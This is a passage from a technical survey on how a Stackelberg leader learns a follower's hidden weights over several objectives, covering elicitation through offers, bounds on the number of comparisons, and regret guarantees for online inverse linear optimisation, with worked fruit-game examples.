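The payoff difference s is (0.2, 0.8) in the fruit game. The table shows what three followers would need to play "help" after "bold", and the leader's utility if it paid in one fruit only.

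| Follower's weight on bananas | Bananas needed | Leader's utility | Apples needed | Leader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | −1.40 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 79.4 | −30.20 | 0.80 | 1.08 |

If the weight on bananas is exactly zero, no number of bananas is enough. Small errors in the weight also matter more near zero. Mistaking a weight of 0.80 for 0.81 changes the number of bananas needed by about 0.01, but mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 changes it by 40.

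The formula is undefined where w_d is zero, and removing those points leaves a set of weights that is bounded but not closed. The guarantee that a continuous function on a compact set is bounded therefore doesn't apply. It does apply if the leader knows a positive lower bound on w_d. For example, if w₁ is at least 0.1, the remaining weights form a compact set and no follower needs more than 7.4 bananas.

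Only payments restricted to one chosen objective have this problem. The safe offer works for every follower in the simplex at the same cost. The leader could also pay in whichever objective the follower values most. With D objectives, the largest weight is at least 1/D, so that payment is at most D times the largest entry of s, or 1.6 units in the fruit game.

Single-objective payments still matter because Srisawad and colleagues prove that under the looser rule, whenever the leader gains from making an offer, some best offer uses only one objective. Their two theorems on convergence to the best offer assume that both players' weights are all strictly positive. Positive follower weights make every single-objective payment finite, but they don't set a common limit for all possible followers. Positive leader weights mean that giving up any objective makes the leader worse off, so there is a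 highest payment worth making.

In the fruit game that limit is 1.4 bananas. If the leader offers that many, "bold" and "help" earn it only 1, which it could get without an offer. It therefore never needs to find out whether a follower requires 7 bananas or 79. Followers with w₁ above 0.4 will accept some offer below 1.4 bananas, and those with w₁ below 0.4 will accept some offer below the apple limit of 0.93. The leader can gain from every possible follower except one with exactly the leader's own weights, 0.4 and 0.6, because that follower values each fruit the same as the leader does.

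### Spheres, balls and negative weights

Other compact sets would have some of the same benefits. The sphere of vectors of length 1 has one point for each direction and leaves out zero. It also allows negative weights, but as *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* notes, requiring a fixed length makes the set non-convex. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of 0.71, and the average of two opposite vectors is zero, so a leader can't just use the centroid as its estimate.

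Filling in the sphere gives a ball, which is convex. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) use a ball to model a junior doctor who learns a senior doctor's priorities by watching which treatments the senior doctor chooses. Some weights can be negative, so a higher cost can count against a treatment. However, the ball contains many points from each ray, and it also contains zero. Their method starts with an estimate of zero and has to replace it with another vector before it can recommend anything.

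Ruling out negative weights gives the leader a lot of information before the game begins. With two objectives, non-negative weights cover a quarter of all directions. With ten, they cover one in 1,024, so the assumption narrows the possibilities as much as ten comparisons that each halve them. With this assumption, a single choice can even determine the weights. Suppose a follower chooses 1 banana over 1 banana and 1 apple. All its weight must then be on bananas, whereas half of all directions would remain if negative weights were possible. The assumption also affects guarantees for learners who can't choose their comparisons. The bounds in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) depend on a measure of the set's width, which is roughly √D for the ball and log(D + 1) for the simplex.

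With negative weights, the leader can no longer assume that the follower prefers more of every good. A follower with weights of 0.5 on bananas and −0.5 on apples gets a utility of 0 from "keep" and 0.3 from "help", so it plays "help" without payment. The safe offer still works because it makes the two outcomes identical, but the follower would refuse if the leader added another 0.1 apples.

### When the true weights are outside the set

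A leader whose weight space is too small may discover the mistake quickly. Suppose that after dealing with similar followers, the leader assumes w₁ is at least 0.85. It plays "bold" and offers 0.35 bananas, which every follower in that set would accept. The real follower needs 0.4 and refuses, leaving the leader with 0.1 instead of 1.42. No weights in the assumed set fit the refusal, so the feasible region is empty.

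Suppose the set of possible weights is compact and ties count as allowed. If no weights in the set fit an endless record of choices, then some finite part of the record already rules them all out. The leader will therefore eventually notice the contradiction, although it won't know whether it assumed the wrong set or the follower made a mistake.

The more troublesome case is when some weights in the set fit everything the leader sees. For example, a follower who mildly dislikes apples might have raw weights of 0.9 on bananas and −0.1 on apples. It gets 0.8 from "keep" and 0.7 from "help", so it needs only 0.11 bananas. A leader using the simplex believes that no follower would accept less than 0.2. The follower accepts every offer in the leader's binary search, so the estimate of w₁ approaches 1 and the offer settles at 0.2. No observation contradicts the estimate, so the leader gives 0.09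 bananas more than it needs to in every later round.

Aswani and colleagues distinguish two goals for an estimator, and in such cases it can meet the first without the second. An estimator is risk consistent if, with enough data, its predictions become as good as the assumed set allows. It is estimation consistent if it approaches the true parameters, which requires a correct model and identifiable parameters. The leader who settles at 0.2 bananas correctly predicts every reply to its own offers, but its estimate can never reach the true weights.

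The leader therefore has a reason to test the edge of the weight space if its estimate keeps moving towards it. The leader could play "cautious" and offer 0.15 bananas, which no follower with non-negative weights would accept. If the follower refuses, the leader earns 1 that round instead of the 1.48 it gets from "bold" with an offer of 0.2. If the follower accepts, the leader knows that its weight space was too small, and finding the true threshold would save it about 0.036 in each remaining round.

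## How many comparisons are needed

After four offers in the fruit game, the leader had cut the range of possible banana weights to a sixteenth of its original length. In general, the number of comparisons a leader needs depends on how many objectives there are, since more objectives mean more weights to find, and on whether it can choose the comparisons it sees. It also depends on whether the leader wants to know the weights themselves or only to predict the follower's next choice.

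Ge and colleagues treat predicting the follower's choices and recovering its weights as separate goals. An estimate predicts well if it gives the right answer to all but a small share ε of the comparisons likely to come up. It recovers the weights if it lies within a small distance ε of the true ones. In the earlier example of a follower who mildly dislikes apples, the leader's estimate predicted every reply correctly but was wrong about the weights. An accurate estimate can also predict badly. If the true banana weight is 0.8, an estimate of 0.799 is wrong about every offer that tests a number between 0.799 and 0.8. Late in a binary search, nearly all of the leader's offers test numbers this close to the true weight.

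### Random comparisons

Suppose pairs of payoff vectors arrive at random from a fixed source, and the leader sees which one an exact follower picks. To predict all but a share ε of future choices, with probability at least 1 − δ, Ge and colleagues show that it is enough to see on the order of

(1/ε)(D + log(1/δ))

comparisons. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 600 for three objectives and 1,300 for ten, leaving aside a constant factor.

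The proof turns the task into a standard machine learning problem. The difference x − y is a point in D-dimensional space, and the follower's choice shows which side of a flat boundary through the origin the point is on. If a given set of weights would mispredict more than 1% of pairs, each random comparison has more than a 1% chance of contradicting it. The probability that it correctly predicts 500 comparisons is therefore below 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

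There are infinitely many wrong weights, though, and some might fit every comparison by chance. The D in the formula accounts for this. The n comparisons divide the weight space into at most about n^(D−1) cells, and all weights in a cell give the same answers, so the leader has only a limited number of different predictors to rule out. Hopkins and colleagues give the general form of this result, in which the same formula is also a lower limit in the worst case, up to a constant. Using random data more cleverly therefore can't remove the factor of 1/ε.

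The guarantee covers only pairs from the same source as those the leader learned from. If the leader learns from rounds without offers and then starts making offers, it creates comparisons that the source never produced, and the 1% error rate may not hold for them.

Recovering the weights from random comparisons can be impossible. In an example from Ge and colleagues, one option in each comparison is better in every objective, so the leader can predict every choice before seeing any. However many comparisons it sees, it learns nothing about the weights.

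How often such pairs occur depends on the number of objectives. If all payoffs are independent and uniformly random, either option is equally likely to be better on each objective, so the chance that the same option is better on all D is 2^(1−D). That is a half with two objectives, a quarter with three and 1 in 512 with ten. With two objectives, a leader watching random pairs therefore learns nothing about the weights from about half its observations. Recovering the weights becomes impossible only if the source produces no other kind of pair.

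Even informative random comparisons narrow the range of possible weights slowly. With two objectives, each comparison tests whether w₁ is above some number. If these numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then after n comparisons the nearest tested number on each side of the true weight is about 1/n away on average, so the remaining interval is about 2/n long. Narrowing the interval to a length of 0.01 takes about 200 random comparisons, while a binary search takes seven.

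### Comparisons chosen freely

A learner that can invent both payoff vectors needs far fewer comparisons. Ge and colleagues prove that it can recover the weights to within distance ε using on the order of D log(√D/ε) comparisons. Their method runs a binary search along each of D − 1 perpendicular directions across the simplex.

With three objectives, the first direction could be w₃. The learner lets the follower choose between one unit of the third objective and half a unit of every objective. The weights sum to 1, so the second option is worth 0.5 to any follower, and the choice shows whether w₃ is at least 0.5. The learner then replaces the half with 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the choice, and continues halving the range of possible values. The perpendicular direction is w₁ − w₂. To test whether this difference is at least 0.2, the learner lets the follower choose between one unit of the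 first objective and one unit of the second plus 0.2 units of every objective.

When the searches end, the true weights lie in a small box with D − 1 equal sides, and the learner takes its centre as the estimate. The diagonal of such a box is √(D − 1) times its side. For the centre to be within ε of every point in the box, each side can be at most 2ε/√(D − 1). The simplex is nowhere more than √2 across, so each search takes

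log₂(√(D − 1)/(√2 ε))

steps, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this comes to 7 comparisons with two objectives, 14 with three (two searches of 7) and 72 with ten (nine searches of 8).

Other methods have weaker guarantees. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves that for any flat cut a modeller might want, some pair of payoff vectors produces it, and gives an explicit upper bound on the number of comparisons its own method needs. Starting from the whole simplex, with the error measured on the first D − 1 of D weights, the bound is 30 comparisons for three objectives and 801 for ten. Each round of the method makes D − 1 perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible region. The proof uses only the guaranteed reduction in the ball's radius per round, which with ten objectives is only about 6%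 for nine cuts.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for their sieving method that grows roughly with D² and the square of log(1/ε). In their simulations, combining sieving with cutting nevertheless took about as many comparisons as Ge and colleagues' method. They also tested the combined method on people, who compared heart transplant policies on six objectives. The 26 who finished answered roughly 40 comparisons each, while 22 others gave up after about eight on average. A leader in a repeated game doesn't have to keep anyone's attention, but each comparison takes up a round of play.

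### The fewest comparisons that could work

A counting argument shows how much room for improvement is left. Divide the weight space into cells about ε wide. Since D − 1 weights are unknown, there are about (1/ε)^(D−1) cells. To identify the right one, the leader needs a different record of answers for each cell, and q yes-or-no answers can produce only 2^q different records. So 2^q must be at least (1/ε)^(D−1), which means

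q ≥ (D − 1) log₂(1/ε).

This slightly overstates the requirement, because weights that sum to 1 can't all be large, so many of the cells lie outside the simplex. A stricter version counts estimates instead of cells. Each record leads to one estimate, which is accurate enough only for true weights within ε of it, so 2^q balls of radius ε have to cover the simplex. 2^q must therefore be at least the simplex's volume divided by a ball's, which gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons any method needs in the worst case.

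| Objectives | Cells, roughly, at ε = 0.01 | Answers needed to tell them apart | Strict minimum | Enough with binary searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 10^18 | 60 | 42 | 72 |

With two objectives, binary search is optimal. With ten, a better method might save up to 30 comparisons. Each extra decimal place of accuracy raises both the minimum number of comparisons and the number the binary searches need by about 3.3 per unknown weight, or about 30 in total with ten objectives.

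Zilberstein and colleagues prove a minimum of the same order, D log(1/ε), by a similar argument. The counting does not require the answers to be comparisons. Hopkins and colleagues cite a bound of this order for a related classification problem, and that bound holds for any yes-or-no questions.

A follower with more than two replies can reveal more in one round. With four replies, the minimum for ten objectives falls from 42 rounds to 21. The extra replies help mainly while the leader is still learning the follower's best responses. Once the leader knows the best response to an action and makes an offer for another reply, the follower either takes the offer or stays with its best response, so there are only two possible outcomes.

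### Which comparisons a leader can pose

The fast method constructs both payoff vectors in each pair from scratch, but a leader can only add to an existing reply, so the leader may not be able to make every cut the method requires.

Let s again be the best response's payoff vector minus the alternative's. The follower accepts an offer c for the alternative if w·(c − s) ≥ 0. Suppose the leader wants to cut the weight space along w·h = 0, where h has both positive and negative entries. Then c − s must be a multiple of h, so

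c = s + kh

for some non-zero number k, and no entry of c may be negative. If k is negative, the cut is the same but acceptance and refusal swap meanings.

If the best response is better than the alternative in every objective, all the entries of s are positive. The leader can make any cut by choosing k small enough to keep every entry of c positive. Suppose the best response has payoffs (1, 1, 1) and the alternative has payoffs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The leader can test whether w₃ is at least 0.5 by offering (0, 0, 1). It can test whether w₁ is at least w₂ by offering (1, 0, 0.5), which raises the alternative's payoffs to (1.5, 0.5, 1).

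Pairs in which one reply is better in every objective made it impossible for Ge and colleagues' passive learner to recover the weights. If the leader can make offers, these pairs are the most useful ones it can have, and one is enough to run the whole search. The fruit game has one such pair, but they are rare in random games with many objectives, hence the figure of 1 in 512.

If the alternative is better than the best response in some objective, the leader can make only some cuts. In the earlier three-objective example, the follower chose (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) over (0.1, 0.7, 0.3), so s is (0.5, −0.5, −0.2). To test whether w₂ is at least w₃, the leader would need an offer of the form (0.5, k − 0.5, −k − 0.2). No such offer exists, because the second entry requires k to be at least 0.5 and the third requires it to be at most −0.2.

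An offer can only make the alternative more attractive, so any follower who would have chosen it without an offer still chooses it with one. The new boundary therefore can't cross the old one inside the triangle, although the two may meet at its edge. The leader can make any cut that stays on one side of the old boundary. With two objectives, the boundaries are points, and this restriction doesn't limit the leader because it has already ruled out the weights on the other side.

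The missing cuts make the search less efficient, but the leader can still find the weights. The threshold for a payment in objective d alone is (w·s)/w_d. The numerator is the same for every objective, so the weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the thresholds. In the fruit game, the thresholds are 0.4 bananas and 1.6 apples. Their reciprocals, 2.5 and 0.625, are in the ratio 4 to 1, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The leader can therefore find the weights with one binary search per objective, provided that the follower strictly prefers its best response and gives every objective some weight. This takes D searches, one more than the fast method, and the searches may be long if some thresholds are very high.

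The stricter rule's cap on offers sometimes rules out nothing. If the best response is better in every objective, and the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's loss in every objective, then a small k keeps c close to s and below the cap. The cap therefore left every cut available in the fruit game, where the leader receives (2.4, 1) from "bold" and "help" and the follower loses (0.2, 0.8). Such offers rely heavily on the follower choosing exactly, because its two options have nearly identical payoff vectors.

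The cap matters when the leader has too little to give. Suppose "bold" and "help" brought the leader 2.4 bananas but only 0.5 apples. Its largest permitted offer would raise the follower's payoff from (0.8, 0.2) to (3.2, 0.7), and the follower would accept if 3.2w₁ + 0.7(1 − w₁) is at least 1, or w₁ is at least 0.12. Followers with a lower weight on bananas would refuse every offer for this reply, so the leader couldn't use these offers to tell them apart. Since none of them would accept a deal for this reply, telling them apart would matter only if it helped the leader with some other action.

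### Learning a whole payoff table instead

A leader who knows none of the follower's payoffs, as in most research on Stackelberg games, has a much harder task. In the method of Letchford and colleagues, this leader searches the space of randomised strategies for the boundaries between regions that draw different replies. It tries random strategies until it has hit every region, and then uses binary searches between points in different regions to locate each boundary. With m leader actions, n follower actions and payoffs written in L bits, the number of observations is on the order of

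F n log n + m n² L,

where 1/F is the share of the space that the smallest region takes up.

The second term is manageable, but the first can be very large because a random strategy is unlikely to hit a very small region. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* points out that F can be as large as about 2^(mL), which is around a million for a leader with two actions and 10-bit payoffs. The paper's method avoids this by testing the corners of the regions it has mapped so far, but the number of corners is exponential when both players have many actions.

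The same paper proves that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, using a game in which the leader knows every payoff except which half of its m actions makes the follower choose one valuable reply. Each possible half has a separate tiny region of strategies that would produce this reply. A strategy outside the right region gets the same response whichever half is the true one, so the leader has to test the regions one by one. With 20 actions, there are 184,756 regions.

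By the counting argument, 18 yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 184,756 possibilities only if each question splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Here, almost every answer is no, and each no rules out a single possibility. The binary searches for weights are fast because the leader can choose balanced questions.

Later work has removed assumptions, but the number of observations needed still grows exponentially. Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed that the corner-testing method can need exponentially many observations in L if the random strategies it picks take too many digits to write down. They limit the digits, which keeps the number of observations polynomial in L, but it still grows exponentially with the number of actions. Bollini and colleagues use the same hiding idea in their proof about followers of random types. They construct about 2^(2L) games, each of which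 rewards the leader only in its own small region.

The difficulty can also come from the follower's memory. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that if the follower learns from past play instead of responding only to the current strategy, a leader who wants to test a different strategy may need many rounds just to shift the historical average. It cites games in which learning the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds against one common class of learners. By contrast, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, found that exponentially many rounds are no longer needed if the follower makes random errors of a known kind.

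Knowing the payoff vectors greatly reduces what the leader has to learn. With 20 leader actions, five replies and three objectives, the leader has to learn two weights instead of a table of 100 payoffs. More importantly, the leader can't miss a valuable reply just because it hasn't tried the right action. For any weights, it can calculate the follower's response to every action and offer, so it can work out in advance which comparison would split the remaining possibilities most evenly. The number of actions doesn't appear in D log(√D/ε).

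Known structure has a similar effect in security games, where a defender protects targets and an attacker picks one. The attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender covers that target. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* uses this fact to replace a search over all the corners of a region with a single well-chosen observation, and it needs on the order of n³L observations in total for n targets.

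### What is proved for the game with offers

Srisawad and colleagues prove in two theorems that their leader's offers converge to the best offer as the number of rounds goes to infinity. One theorem covers games with two objectives, where the leader calculates acceptance probabilities from the whole feasible region. The other covers any number of objectives, where the leader picks one set of weights from the region and assumes a 50% chance of acceptance. Both theorems assume that the weights are strictly positive, that the looser rule on offers applies, that some offer is worth making, and that the leader already knows the best response to each of its actions.

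Neither theorem gives a finite-sample bound, so the theorems don't show whether the leader gets close to the best offer after 20 rounds or 20,000. The leader chooses offers based on what it expects to earn, and many of those offers cut the feasible region far from its middle or not at all. In a 40-round simulation of the fruit game, the leader that used the whole feasible region had an offer refused in round 3, stopped experimenting shortly afterwards, and gave more than it needed to from then on.

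A leader that only wanted to find the weights could do so in a bounded number of rounds. Suppose there are three objectives and the follower has one reply that is worse than its best response in all of them. After one round to observe the best response, the leader could pose Ge and colleagues' comparisons as offers and locate the weights to within 0.01 in 14 more rounds. That count doesn't include what the leader would give up in the offers the follower accepted or lose when the follower refused.

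## Learning when the leader cannot choose the comparisons

The 14-round search for three weights works because the leader designs each comparison. Many leaders can't do this. The rules may forbid offers, or the payoff tables may change from round to round with the weather, the customer or the stock on hand. Even a leader that can choose its actions freely may play the one with the highest payoff for itself. The comparisons it sees then depend on its own payoffs rather than on what it needs to learn.

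Researchers study this problem under the name online inverse linear optimisation. Each round goes as follows:

1. A set of options arrives, each with a known payoff vector.
2. A learner predicts which option an agent with hidden linear utility will choose.
3. The agent chooses the option with the highest utility.
4. The learner sees the choice, but not the utility of any option.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) contrasts a learner that cannot choose which options arise with a firm doing market research, which designs the questionnaire that consumers answer.

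In the Stackelberg game, the agent is the follower and the options are its replies. The leader's action fixes the payoff vectors of those replies, so each action gives the follower a different menu, and an offer changes one item on that menu. The strongest guarantees hold for any sequence of menus, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing all the earlier predictions, so they also hold when the leader picks menus to earn as much as possible.

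The learner's score is its prediction regret. If the follower chooses xₜ in round t and the learner predicted x̂ₜ, then

prediction regret = Σₜ w·(xₜ − x̂ₜ).

This is the total utility the follower would lose, measured by its own weights, if it took the predicted replies instead of its best ones. The leader can see when a prediction is wrong, but not how much the error adds to the total.

### Correcting an estimate

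The simplest method keeps a single estimate of the weights and corrects it after each wrong prediction. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.2), the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), and the menu is the earlier one with payoffs (1, 0), (0.7, 0.6) and (0, 1).

1. Under the estimate, the three replies are worth 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, so the leader predicts (0.7, 0.6).
2. The follower chooses (1, 0), which is worth 0.8 to it. The predicted reply is worth only 0.68, so the round adds 0.12 to the prediction regret.
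3. The leader subtracts the predicted payoff vector from the observed one and gets the difference vector (0.3, −0.6).
4. It adds a multiple of this vector to its estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the result is (0.65, 0.2).
5. These numbers sum to 0.85, so the leader moves to the nearest weights that sum to 1, which are (0.725, 0.275).

The new estimate ranks (1, 0) first, so the leader will predict correctly if the same menu comes back.

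The correction goes in the right direction for a simple reason. The follower preferred its choice to the predicted reply, so w·(x − x̂) is at least zero. The prediction was the best reply under the estimate ŵ, so ŵ·(x − x̂) is at most zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

(w − ŵ)·(x − x̂) ≥ 0,

which means that the difference vector points at least partly from the estimate towards the true weights. In the example this product is 0.27. It consists of the 0.12 of prediction regret and the 0.15 by which the estimate favoured the wrong reply. Any limit on the sum of these products is therefore also a limit on the prediction regret.

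A correction can still overshoot. Suppose the next menu has payoffs (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.7). The follower prefers the first by 0.04, but the second scores higher under the estimate of (0.725, 0.275). The difference vector is (0.2, −0.6), and another step of size 0.5 takes the estimate to (0.925, 0.075), further from the truth. A step of size 0.1 would have moved it closer, to (0.765, 0.235).

### From √T to ln T

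Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, credit Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider with the first guarantee for this problem, in 2017. It covers the method just described, which is a form of gradient descent. A correction of step size η lowers the squared distance to the true weights by 2η times the product above, and raises it by η² times the squared length of the difference vector. Suppose that no two possible weight vectors are more than A apart, and no two payoff vectors on the same menu are more than K apart. Adding up the changes over T rounds gives

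prediction regret ≤ A²/(2η) + ηTK²/2.

Shortening the steps raises the first term and lowers the second. The limit is smallest when η = A/(K√T), where it equals AK√T. With two objectives and payoffs between 0 and 1, A and K are at most √2, so the limit is at most 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds that is 200, or 0.02 per round. A longer game has a higher limit on the total but a lower limit per round.

A leader who keeps the whole feasible region can use more of the information in the follower's choices. If every mistake with a loss above some accuracy ε removes a fixed share of the region, only about D log(1/ε) such mistakes can happen before the region is too small to allow another. The smaller mistakes add at most εT in total. With ε set to 1/T, they add at most 1, so the total loss is of order D ln T.

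The hard part is ensuring that mistakes that lead to large losses also shrink the region. Besbes and colleagues measure the region by its angle. If all the remaining weight vectors lie within an angle α of some central direction, a leader who uses that direction as its estimate can lose at most sin α in the next round. In their scaling, the weight vector has length 1 and no two payoff vectors on a menu are more than 1 apart. After the four-round search in the fruit game, when w₁ had been narrowed to between 0.75 and 0.8125, α was about 2.7 degrees and the largest possible loss was about 0.05.

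Besbes and colleagues proved that always using the central direction can make prediction regret grow in proportion to T. When there are several objectives, an unlucky sequence of menus can cause a substantial loss every round while revealing almost nothing new about the weights. They fix this by replacing the region with a smoother cone that contains it and skipping the update when the prediction was nearly right. Any menu that causes a large loss then also reveals information about the weights, which limits regret to order D⁴ ln T.

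In the same year, Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to D ln T with a method that cuts through a region's centroid. Both methods must store every past comparison, and Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centroid method takes at least on the order of D⁵T³ operations per round. They matched its guarantee with a much faster method, the online Newton step. It replaces the list of comparisons with a D × D matrix that records the directions of past difference vectors. The learner then makes shorter corrections in directions it has already explored than in new ones, and the number of operations per round doesn't grow with T.

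### A limit that does not depend on T

With two objectives, the total loss can stay bounded however long the game lasts. The possible weights form a range of angles, and the leader uses the middle of the range as its estimate. Each mistake that causes a loss rules out at least half of the range, which roughly halves the largest possible next loss. The quarter-plane of non-negative weights extends 45 degrees either side of its middle, so in Besbes and colleagues' scaling the losses are at most sin 45°, sin 22.5°, sin 11.25° and so on, which add up to less than 1.5.

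With three or more objectives, the region can become long and thin, and a mistake may not shorten it along its longest direction. A second method from Gollapudi and colleagues kept the total finite, but the limit grew exponentially with the number of objectives. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) was the first to prove a finite limit for arbitrary menus that grows only in proportion to D.

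The ln T in the earlier argument comes from choosing one accuracy ε and treating every smaller mistake as if it cost ε, round after round. Dewasurendra works at the accuracies 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on all at once:

1. At each accuracy, the learner spreads a finite set of candidate weights over the weight space, so that one of them is close enough to the truth. Each candidate has some votes.
2. A reply passes a candidate's test if, under that candidate's weights, it is within the chosen accuracy of the best reply on the menu. The learner predicts the reply that collects the most votes across all the accuracies.
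3. When the follower chooses, the learner deletes every candidate whose test the chosen reply failed. It doubles the votes of every candidate whose test the chosen reply passed and the predicted reply failed.

The total number of votes never rises. The predicted reply had at least as many votes as the chosen one, so the deletions remove at least as many votes as the doubling adds. At each accuracy, the candidate close to the truth is never deleted, and its votes double whenever the predicted reply is worse for the follower than the chosen one by more than twice that accuracy. Its votes can't exceed the total, so predictions this bad can happen only a limited number of times.

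The limit on the number of mistakes above a given size rises slowly as that size shrinks. For example, if at most 4j mistakes can each cause a loss of more than 1/2ʲ, the total loss from all mistakes is at most 4 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 8. For three objectives and payoffs between 0 and 1, Dewasurendra's formula limits the total loss over the whole game to about 27.

This method has two drawbacks for a leader. First, the number of candidates it needs grows roughly as T to a power proportional to D, although with two objectives the total work grows only as T². Second, the winning reply might not be best under any single set of weights, so the leader would have a prediction but no estimate of the weights to use in pricing an offer.

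A month later, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed both drawbacks. Its learner commits to an estimate before each menu arrives and updates it in about D² operations. Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result with no human help after the first prompt.

Cai and colleagues' method, like the Newton method, keeps a matrix H of explored directions. Earlier proofs bounded the corrections using the logarithm of H's determinant, which keeps growing with T. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of H^(−1/2), which starts at D and can only fall towards zero. Each correction reduces the trace in proportion to the squared length of the difference vector, as measured by H. Because the trace cannot fall below zero, the bound on all the corrections together does not depend on T.

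Two more papers reduced the dependence on D. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proved a regret bound of order √D for a randomised method that is not known to run in polynomial time. The constant in the proof is 2²¹ (about two million), so the bound improves on Cai and colleagues' guarantee only with more than about ten billion objectives. In October, Gupta and colleagues obtained a bound of 13√D with an efficient, deterministic method that also keeps an explicit estimate.

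In Cai and colleagues' method, every direction recorded in the matrix permanently shortens later corrections in that direction, so the method has to keep each entry small to avoid getting stuck. This raises the limit by a factor of √D. Gupta and colleagues' learner improves on this by deleting an entry once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the entry was made. With three objectives, the limit falls from about 62 to 22, on a scale where the worst possible mistake counts as 2.

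### The number of objectives and the scale of the payoffs

Sakaue and colleagues proved in 2025 that prediction regret must grow in proportion to D. The later √D results use a different scale, which is why they seem to conflict with this bound.

In the 2025 proof, each weight is either 1/√D or −1/√D, with equal probability. The menu in round i offers amounts of objective i only, from −(B/4)√D to (B/4)√D, where B is fixed, so the menus get wider as D grows. Nothing in the earlier rounds reveals the sign of weight i, so the learner loses B/4 on average in each of the first D rounds, or BD/4 in total. The √D guarantees, however, assume that weights and payoff vectors have length at most 1. Under that limit, B is at most 4/√D, so the total loss of BD/4 is at most √D.

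For example, with 100 objectives and B = 1, the amounts on each menu run from −2.5 to 2.5 and the learner loses 25 on average. If the same menus are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, it loses 10. Cai and colleagues also use rescaling to reconcile a lower bound of D/2 from Dewasurendra. The weights in Dewasurendra's example are all 1 or −1, so the weight vector has length √D, and shrinking it to length 1 turns D/2 into √D/2.

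All these examples rely on hiding the sign of each weight, which the leader in the Stackelberg game already knows. The width-based limit mentioned earlier, which Sakaue proved in November 2026, takes account of this. It is of order KW, where K is again the largest distance between two payoff vectors on a menu and W is the width of the weight set, roughly how far the set extends in a random direction. For a random vector z, the largest value of w·z over the unit ball is the length of z, typically about √D. Over the simplex, it is the largest entry of z, which grows at most as fast as log(D + 1) for the random vectors used to define W. With 1,000 objectives, √D is about 32 and log(D + 1) is about 7. With three objectives, the two are nearly equal, and the unstated constant matters more.

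The log(D + 1) factor accounts for the limit's full dependence on D only if K stays fixed. When payoffs can take any value from 0 to 1, K can be as large as √D, so the limit is of order √D log(D + 1) for the simplex and of order D for the ball. Sakaue also proved that the dependence on width is the best possible, but the proof for the simplex covers a broader class of learning problems, so a better limit may exist for predicting a follower's choices.

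The learner's loss must grow somewhat with D, even on the simplex. Suppose the follower cares about only one of 1,024 objectives. Each menu has two replies, one scoring 1 on half of the objectives still in doubt and the other scoring 1 on the other half. Any prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the learner loses 1 each time it is wrong. Finding the objective takes ten rounds, so the learner loses 5 on average.

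| Work | Order of the limit on prediction regret | Assumed size of weights and menus |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | AK√T | weights at most A apart, menus at most K across |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | D⁴ ln T | weights of length 1, menus at most 1 across |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | D ln T | both in the unit ball |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | BD ln T | any bounded sets; B limits the product of a weight difference and a payoff difference |
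| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | RKD | weights of length at most R, menus at most K across |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | D | both in the unit ball |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √D, on average | both in the unit ball |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √D | both in the unit ball |
| Sakaue, November 2026 | KW | weight set of width W, menus at most K across |

### Good predictions with the wrong weights

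A leader can predict well with the wrong weights, as in the case of the follower who dislikes apples. In the earlier example, the leader's estimate of w₁ was 0.725 after its single correction. If the same menu comes back every round, the leader's prediction regret never rises again, and the same would be true of any estimate above 0.667.

The difference between the two estimates starts to matter when the leader uses them in another game, even though both predicted every earlier choice correctly. Suppose the leader moves to the fruit game, where a follower with w₁ = 0.8 needs 0.4 bananas to play "help". With an estimate of 0.725, the leader offers 0.503 bananas. The follower accepts, but the leader loses 0.04 by offering more than it needed to. With an estimate of 0.9, the leader offers only 0.289 bananas, so the follower refuses and the leader gets 1.3 less than it could have.

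The refusal counts towards the prediction regret, because the offer created a new menu and the leader predicted the wrong reply. But it adds only 0.089, the utility the follower would have lost by accepting, while the leader's loss is about fifteen times as large.

### When a near-tie costs the leader a lot

The ratio between the two losses is not fixed. For example, a client, who moves first, can rely on a contractor or buy insurance. The contractor cares about money and free time.

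| Client plays | Contractor plays | Contractor gets (money, free time) | Client's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| rely | deliver | (1, 0) | 1 |
| rely | delay | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| insure | either | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

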